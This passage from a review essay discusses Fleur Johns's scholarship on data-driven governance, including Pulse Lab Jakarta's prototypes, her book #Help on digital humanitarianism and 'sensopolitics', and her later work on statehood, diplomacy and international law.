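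The contributors also looked at the lab's projects on financial inclusion, which means getting more people to use banks and other formal financial services. In one, the lab analysed 6.5 million savings and loan records from Cambodia. In another, researchers interviewed 116 small traders on Java, most of them women, about why some traders had taken up financial technology. The researchers found that convenience mattered more to the traders than risk or cost, and that traders relied on people they trusted. The interviews did not establish whether the traders had felt a lack of financial services, because government targets and international indices had already made financial inclusion the problem to solve.

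On that evidence, Scott's kind of criticism is still useful. The lab inherited an index that sorts people into "banked" and "unbanked", which is the sort of simplification he wrote about. The contributors themselves preferred not to return to the old criticism, and asked instead what a ministry has to change before it can plug in a new tool, and what it means politically when officials can swap one data source for another at any time. They worked mostly from annual reports, blogs and project documents, so they learned more about how the lab described itself than about what its staff did each day. Johns had the advantage of interviews and observation there.

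*Tech-based Prototypes in Climate Governance* (Leiter and Petersmann, 2022) examines the same issue through a climate technology competition that the British government ran with private partners before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. Entrants produced prototypes quickly, but the organisers wanted solutions that others could copy and use on a large scale. That requires turning a rough version into a standard product and controlling how it spreads, which is much closer to planning. On this view, prototyping is an early stage in a longer process.

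The debate is about whether prototyping has become a way of governing in its own right or is an addition to the old one. Nobody denies that plans and prototypes exist side by side. The lab's financial projects seem better described as an addition. Haze Gazer is closer to what Johns had in mind, although it too uses the government's complaints system.

Johns answered in the same issue with *State changes*, which briefly described the UN sanctions of the late twentieth century as a forerunner of prototyping. Officials kept adjusting the sanctions, which survived a great deal of criticism. The most familiar case is probably the UN's embargo on Iraq in the 1990s, which harmed so many civilians that the Security Council came under pressure to aim its sanctions at particular people, companies and goods. The Council changed its methods but kept its power to impose sanctions. This history helps Johns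 explain how institutions absorb criticism, but it makes the change she described in 2019 look less recent and less dependent on digital data. It also partly supports her critics, since few bodies are more traditional than the Security Council.

She also suggested that critics could use prototypes and turn that use into criticism from within, instead of attacking them from outside. For example, people living under the haze might use the complaints on a dashboard to show that officials had known about a fire for days. Her own research team engaged with the lab to some extent by writing a post on decision-making for its blog in 2019, which UNSW lists. But Johns thinks institutions have already absorbed a good deal of criticism without giving up power, so she would need to explain why they could not absorb this kind too. The users of a policy dashboard are also mostly officials, and anyone else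 would need access to it and someone obliged to answer them.

### What the tools delivered

Pulse Lab Jakarta tested one of its ideas about saving between 2018 and 2020. Working with Indonesia's financial inclusion council and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to policy, it used social media messages to ask local banking agents to encourage customers to save their loose change. Few agents changed what they told customers, and the lab found no evidence that savings rose. In its report, the lab nonetheless stressed what officials had learned about designing policy around users, including the principle of testing ideas before rolling them out widely.

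There is a reasonable case for that, since a small failed trial costs much less than a failed national programme, and the lab published the result. But if teaching officials to run trials counts as the main achievement, the lab can call almost any trial a success. A finance ministry would want to know how many of these experiments led to a policy that left people better off.

The lab's prototype map of financial services showed cash machines, banks, post offices and banking agents in two areas of Indonesia, with figures such as the driving time to the nearest one. Its designers made it easy to add regions and new kinds of data, but for some time afterwards hardly anyone used it, partly because the data were incomplete and then went out of date. Keeping a map current takes staff and a budget year after year, which a short project doesn't provide.

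Johns has also worked with computer scientists on tools of this kind. She wrote "Nowcasting for Hunger Relief" (2022) with Wayne Wobcke, Caroline Compton, Jayson Lamchek and Siti Mariyah, and its subtitle, which UNSW gives as "a study of promise and perils", suggests a mixed verdict. Nowcasting means using data that arrive quickly to estimate present conditions before official figures come out. It is an obvious way to track hunger, since a household survey can take months. But modellers generally need earlier surveys to build a nowcast and later ones to check it, so the estimates are hardest to verify where statistics are worst. Kirkpatrick didn't expect fast data to replace official statistics. He said in 2014 that they would give useful readings between official releases.

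The lab used to take on a very large number of projects at once, on subjects from disasters to farming. By a count published in *Law and Critique*, it took on 111 from 2015 onwards. By 2022 it was running fewer and spending more time on training, staffing and support, so that ministries would keep using a tool after the project ended. The Asian Development Bank was also paying to expand the neglected map and make it part of the financial inclusion council's regular work.

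## Digital humanitarianism and government by interface

Johns's 2023 book, *#Help*, examines how humanitarian work changes when software companies and data scientists join in. She calls this "digital humanitarianism", which she defines broadly to include development projects and disaster management as well as emergency aid. She regards all of it as a way of governing people that aims to relieve suffering but has sometimes done a great deal of harm.

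In Ravn and Johns, the 2024 interview about the book, Johns said that technology companies have moved into aid, while UN agencies, governments and charities have set up innovation teams of data scientists and engineers. These people use automated tools that analyse data or suggest decisions, and that favour current or very recent information. Much of the work now happens far from any disaster, in data centres and company offices, and relies on satellites and undersea cables. Johns stressed that the change is patchy and has not reached everyone.

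The political scientist Wendy Wong (2024), in a review also titled *#Help*, found this part of the book more successful than its account of what has stayed the same. Aid workers used to be people with medical or technical skills who went somewhere dangerous, but now anyone with an internet connection can contribute from home. Wong also reports Johns's argument that more information can delay help, because agencies put their effort into improving the data instead of conditions on the ground. Johns also worries that constantly refreshed screens draw attention away from the future. Wong suspects this problem appears partly because Johns includes long-term development work, such as Oxfam's, which was never emergency relief.

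### Why she studies interfaces

Johns uses "interface" to mean a surface where people and data systems meet, such as a map, a dashboard or an app for claiming aid. Much research on digital power deals with platforms or with algorithms, the instructions that computers follow. Johns also began with algorithms, but she told the legal scholar Zhonghua Du in *Encounters in International Law* (2026) that she later grew unsure about starting there. It seemed more promising to her to ask where algorithms' training data come from, where the data go and who has rights over them.

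Interfaces are also practical to study because anyone can open a public map and examine it, whereas much of what we know about digital technology in politics has come from leaks or special access. Johns interviewed data scientists for the book, but she wanted readers to be able to look at the tools for themselves and notice that they were already involved. Designers try to make an interface feel effortless, and she wanted to know what that ease hides.

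Wong thought Johns's long survey of other concepts never really explained why this one, which comes from computing and engineering, belonged at the centre. She was struck that Johns had ignored network theory, which already takes relationships as its subject. Network theorists call a person or organisation that connects separate groups a "broker". Wong thought digital tools spread partly because UN agencies and charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières acted as brokers.

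Network theory would probably explain the spread better, but it is less helpful for understanding what a tool does to the people using it, for example when an aid form has no box for what a family needs. A more awkward problem for Johns is that a public interface doesn't show the contracts behind it, which determine who may collect, keep and use a company's data. She covers these contracts in her chapter on law and policy, but Wong thought they came too late in the book.

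### Maps made by volunteers

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), which helped create the Missing Maps project, organises volunteers to map places that other maps leave out or cover badly. They add to OpenStreetMap, a free online map that anyone can edit. Volunteers, who may be on another continent, typically trace roads and buildings from satellite images, and local people add names and details. A relief agency can then use the map to find a village or estimate how many homes a flood has reached.

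According to Wong, Johns accepts that such maps can reveal people whom officials had missed, but she objects that volunteers may come to see mapping as humanitarian work in itself rather than a means of doing it. She also objects that crowdsourcing makes maps cheaper by leaving vulnerable people to document their own conditions, and that opening up the process does not guarantee the people on the map a fairer share of anything.

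Johns compares these projects with older maps of yellow fever in New York and poverty in London. All of them leave out much of the politics of the places they show, but she criticises the digital ones more. People who analyse digital data, she writes, are generally indifferent to where it came from and how it was put together. A volunteer's guess can look the same on the screen as a surveyor's measurement.

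Her point about the burden on residents is the strongest of these. People in a rich city don't have to map their own streets before an ambulance can find them. But for many of the places HOT covers, the realistic alternative was a bad map or none, and it isn't obvious that a crowdsourced map is more distorted than an official one. A resident who finds a mistake in OpenStreetMap can also correct it the same day, which nobody in a poor district of Victorian London could do with a published map.

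### MIND and sensopolitics

After a disaster, officials need to know quickly who has been hurt and where. To help them, the UN interface MIND (Managing Information in Natural Disaster) gathers "non-traditional" data, including social media posts and news reports. The interface does not show the terms on which technology firms and others collected this material.

Statisticians who survey a disaster area choose households by a known method, so they can work out roughly how wrong their estimate might be. This isn't possible with MIND's sources. If posts from one district double overnight, the damage may be worse than anyone thought, or the power may have returned and let people charge their phones. A district with no posts could be fine or in the most trouble.

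Johns uses MIND to argue that governments and international bodies are doing something that older theory does not quite describe. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the term "biopolitics" for government that manages the life and health of populations, through measures such as vaccination and birth statistics. He summed it up as the power to "make live and let die". Johns told Ravn that this remains a powerful idea. The officials who run a tool like MIND still talk about saving lives, but they spend much of their time managing a composite of signals, which software has partly assembled and which may look quite different a few hours later. She calls this a mezzanine, an in-between level where data act on other data.

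Johns calls governing at this level "sensopolitics" and sums it up as "make perceive and let pass". A tool shows people things and encourages them to let those things go by without much notice. An official might see a cluster of posts about a collapsed bridge, watch it grow, and then lose sight of it when the screen refreshes and shows something else.

Wong complained that Johns never really defines sensopolitics in the book, and that the chapter rests largely on MIND. One tool cannot show that humanitarians in general have turned from people to data. Wong wrote that Johns's cases do not show that "data are dominant", even if they are growing more important. Wong also thought Johns separated data too sharply from the people they describe. Analysts use data to sort people into new groups, often without their knowledge, and this sorting can affect what happens to them.

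The formula Johns gave Ravn a few months after Wong's review came out is clearer than what Wong found in the book, but it still leaves a difficulty. Foucault's formula is about what happens to the governed, who live or die, while Johns's seems to be mostly about the people watching the screen, who in MIND's case are mainly officials. If so, sensopolitics may be a theory of how officials' attention works inside biopolitics, and less of a departure from it than the new word suggests. That would also make it easier to test, since a researcher could sit with disaster officials for a week and record which alerts they acted on.

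### Digital and analogue

Wong's complaint about data and people is part of a wider complaint that Johns insists on a "dichotomy" between digital and analogue. Johns took the contrast from writers such as Anthony Wilden, who worked on it in the early 1970s. In *Connection in a Divided World*, the annual lecture of the Asser Institute in The Hague, Johns (2024) explains that digital logic deals in separate values, such as on or off, while analogue logic deals in degrees, like the mercury in a thermometer. International lawyers use both. They class someone as a combatant or a civilian, but they also judge whether a territory is a state by how closely it resembles existing states.

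In the lecture, and again in the interview with Du, Johns called the two "entangled". She told Du that a great deal in law and human relations doesn't fit the contrast, and that she didn't want readers to treat it as an explanation for everything. These remarks answer part of Wong's criticism, though she was not replying to it.

Wong also objects to the book's suggestion that digital data isolate states while analogue dealings relate them, because a piece of data means nothing until someone compares it with another. Machine learning illustrates her point well. A typical model scores how similar one case is to others on a continuous scale, so by Johns's own definition much of what it does is analogue, even though it runs on a digital machine.

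### What data does to statehood

The Montevideo Convention of 1933 gives the best-known legal test of a state, which must have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Johns told Du that Latin American states led the effort behind it. They were challenging a racist "standard of civilisation", under which a people had to convince existing powers that it was civilised enough to count as a state. She chose the convention because every international lawyer knows it. Johns (2022) first used it in *International Law and the Provocations of the Digital*, the published version of her 2021 Kirby Lecture, and then reworked the material into a chapter of *#Help*.

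A state is supposed to have a lasting population, but officials who use tools like MIND increasingly deal with short-lived collections of data that only partly overlap with it.

Johns told Ravn that data give territory a "pixelated" quality, so officials can treat small areas differently for short periods. Her example is the use of mobile phone records to follow people across borders after a disaster. The records may show that people fled to a place others considered unsafe, or that an economy depends more on travelling workers than anyone had realised. She adds that borders have not gone away and that states police them as violently as ever. Borders can also reappear in the data, since governments generally license phone companies country by country.

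States hire technology contractors to do some of their work and try to build their own digital skills. Johns argues that other states and international bodies increasingly judge governments by how much data they hold and use, which she calls a "standard of datafication". A government that knows too little about its land and people risks looking incompetent. She thinks this could, at worst, help another state argue that the government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat on its soil. Some states use that phrase to justify attacking armed groups in a country that has not consented.

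Governments share intelligence and humanitarian information with one another through data systems, some of them highly automated. Johns sees heavy investment in automating more of the dealings between states, with very uneven effects.

The standard of datafication is the most important of these ideas because it identifies who loses. A poor state may have to buy information about its own territory from a foreign company, and Johns told Du that this government must become a customer in order to govern. She doesn't name a state in either interview that came under attack because it lacked data, so the link to the use of force is a warning about what might happen. Expecting governments to have data also has some merit, since a health ministry that doesn't know where children live will miss some of them when it vaccinates. The old standard of civilisation had no comparable benefit for the people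 it excluded, so the parallel works better as a criticism of who sets the standard and who sells the means of meeting it than as a criticism of the standard itself.

### Why technology companies take part

Johns told Ravn that companies such as Google and Microsoft probably do humanitarian work for several reasons. It improves their reputation at a time of public hostility and may help them put off regulation. It brings in new users, who generate new data. It also helps them keep staff, who like to feel that their work does some good. But Johns did not want to present this as Silicon Valley invading the aid world, and much of the book is set in Asian cities such as Jakarta and Bangkok.

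She is more worried about experiments. Aid agencies work in a hurry and often under loose rules, so a company can try things in a disaster that it couldn't or wouldn't try elsewhere. In her conversation with Du, Johns compared this to the history of welfare, in which governments have long tried out new methods on the poorest people before using them on everyone else. One of her examples is IBM's Project Lucy, which brought the company's technology to Africa.

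The American data company Palantir helped the UN's World Food Programme reconfigure the basket of foods it distributes. Johns assumes that the agency told Palantir not to reduce the nutritional value. She objects that a contractor treats the basket as a calculation of cost and nutrients. An international organisation, she says, has historically also considered how people came to be hungry and what relationship it should have with them.

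This fairly describes what contractors are paid to do, but she offers no evidence that anyone ate worse as a result. If the same money bought more food, the families receiving it may well have been pleased. The agency's own logisticians probably didn't spend much time on the causes of hunger either when they were choosing which foods to supply. Her argument about what happens afterwards is stronger. If the company keeps what it learned and sells it, the people in the trial get no share of the proceeds and probably never knew they were in one.

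### Openings for people who object

Johns told Ravn that she could have written a wholly gloomy book, but she chose to look for openings. People can sometimes use a tool in ways nobody planned, as with the prototypes she had studied earlier. For example, villagers might use a site for reporting flood damage to report a landlord. Johns calls such use "off-label", borrowing the medical term for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose.

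The people who run the tools know this too, and they work to decide who counts as a proper user and which reports to ignore. Johns points out that, along with the troublemakers, they shut out many of the people the aid is for. They badly want these people's data but have no interest in feedback that doesn't fit. On her own evidence, off-label use seems a rather weak form of protest.

In 2026 Johns gave Du more substantial examples. Māori communities in New Zealand are building their own language datasets and training models on them to gain some control over how AI handles the Māori language. She also mentioned pilot projects that Amsterdam and Barcelona have run to hold residents' data in common and return its value to the city. The Māori communities own their datasets, and the residents have the support of a city council. None of the examples comes from a disaster zone, however, and Johns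 acknowledged that a small Pacific island state has far less bargaining power than China, India or the United States.

Johns discusses data contracts late in *#Help*. Wong explains that an aid organisation has to accept a company's terms to get its data, and that those terms can hinder humanitarian work. But an agency as large as the World Food Programme could presumably refuse some terms or insist on publishing the contract. This would probably be more effective than redesigning a dashboard by misusing it.

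### Since *#Help*

Wong also wished that Johns had gone beyond humanitarianism to fields such as immigration and human rights, where data have brought just as much change. *Global Governance by Data* (2026), a collection Johns co-edited, covers some of those fields. The contributors discussed drafts in Edinburgh in September 2022, and UNSW Allens Hub's *Workshop at Edinburgh University leads to upcoming publication* (2022) gave 2023 as the publication date, but Cambridge University Press later scheduled the book for July 2026, with a free online edition. A bookseller's listing put the hardback at about 30 September.

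According to the publisher's description of *Global Governance by Data*, AI and automated decision-making are changing how people understand and govern global problems, and bringing new inequality and violence. The editors' introduction is tentatively titled "Groping for the shape of things". Karen Yeung writes about governments that use machine learning to score citizens, Claudia Aradau about surveillance and asylum, and Jake Goldenfein about who the "human in the loop" is meant to be when a person supervises an automated decision. Another chapter is about the Argo floats, which drift around the oceans collecting scientific data.

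Johns has also moved away from technology as her main subject. In the Asser lecture, she asked how international lawyers can speak of a "community" without pretending that everyone shares the same values. She looked at recent cases in the International Court of Justice, including The Gambia's claim that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya and South Africa's claim against Israel over Gaza. In her view, the states bringing these cases were forming "attenuated" communities, limited and often temporary alliances against a particular kind of violence whose members may disagree about much else.

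In November 2024 Johns gave two lectures at Edinburgh. One was about "tech diplomacy", according to Edinburgh Law School (2024). The other became an article in the *Edinburgh Law Review*, "International Legal Critique Now: Neo-Presentism in International Law", as she explained in a post on Bluesky. In the article, Johns argues that international lawyers who write about time have said very little about how their profession makes the present. They tend to look for traces of history in the present or move quickly to the future. She uses "neo-presentist" for a growing body of scholarship that gives the present more attention. Her position is compatible with her earlier criticism of dashboards for keeping aid workers in the here and now if she was objecting to letting a software company decide what the present looks like.

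In the two interviews, Johns talks about AI mostly in terms of who owns the data and who gets to build with them. She does not discuss catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate the most powerful models. Her current research is on the law of diplomatic and consular relations, which she studies partly as a source of ideas for how people might deal with machines. She told Du that she expected to do much less of this research for about five years while she is dean.
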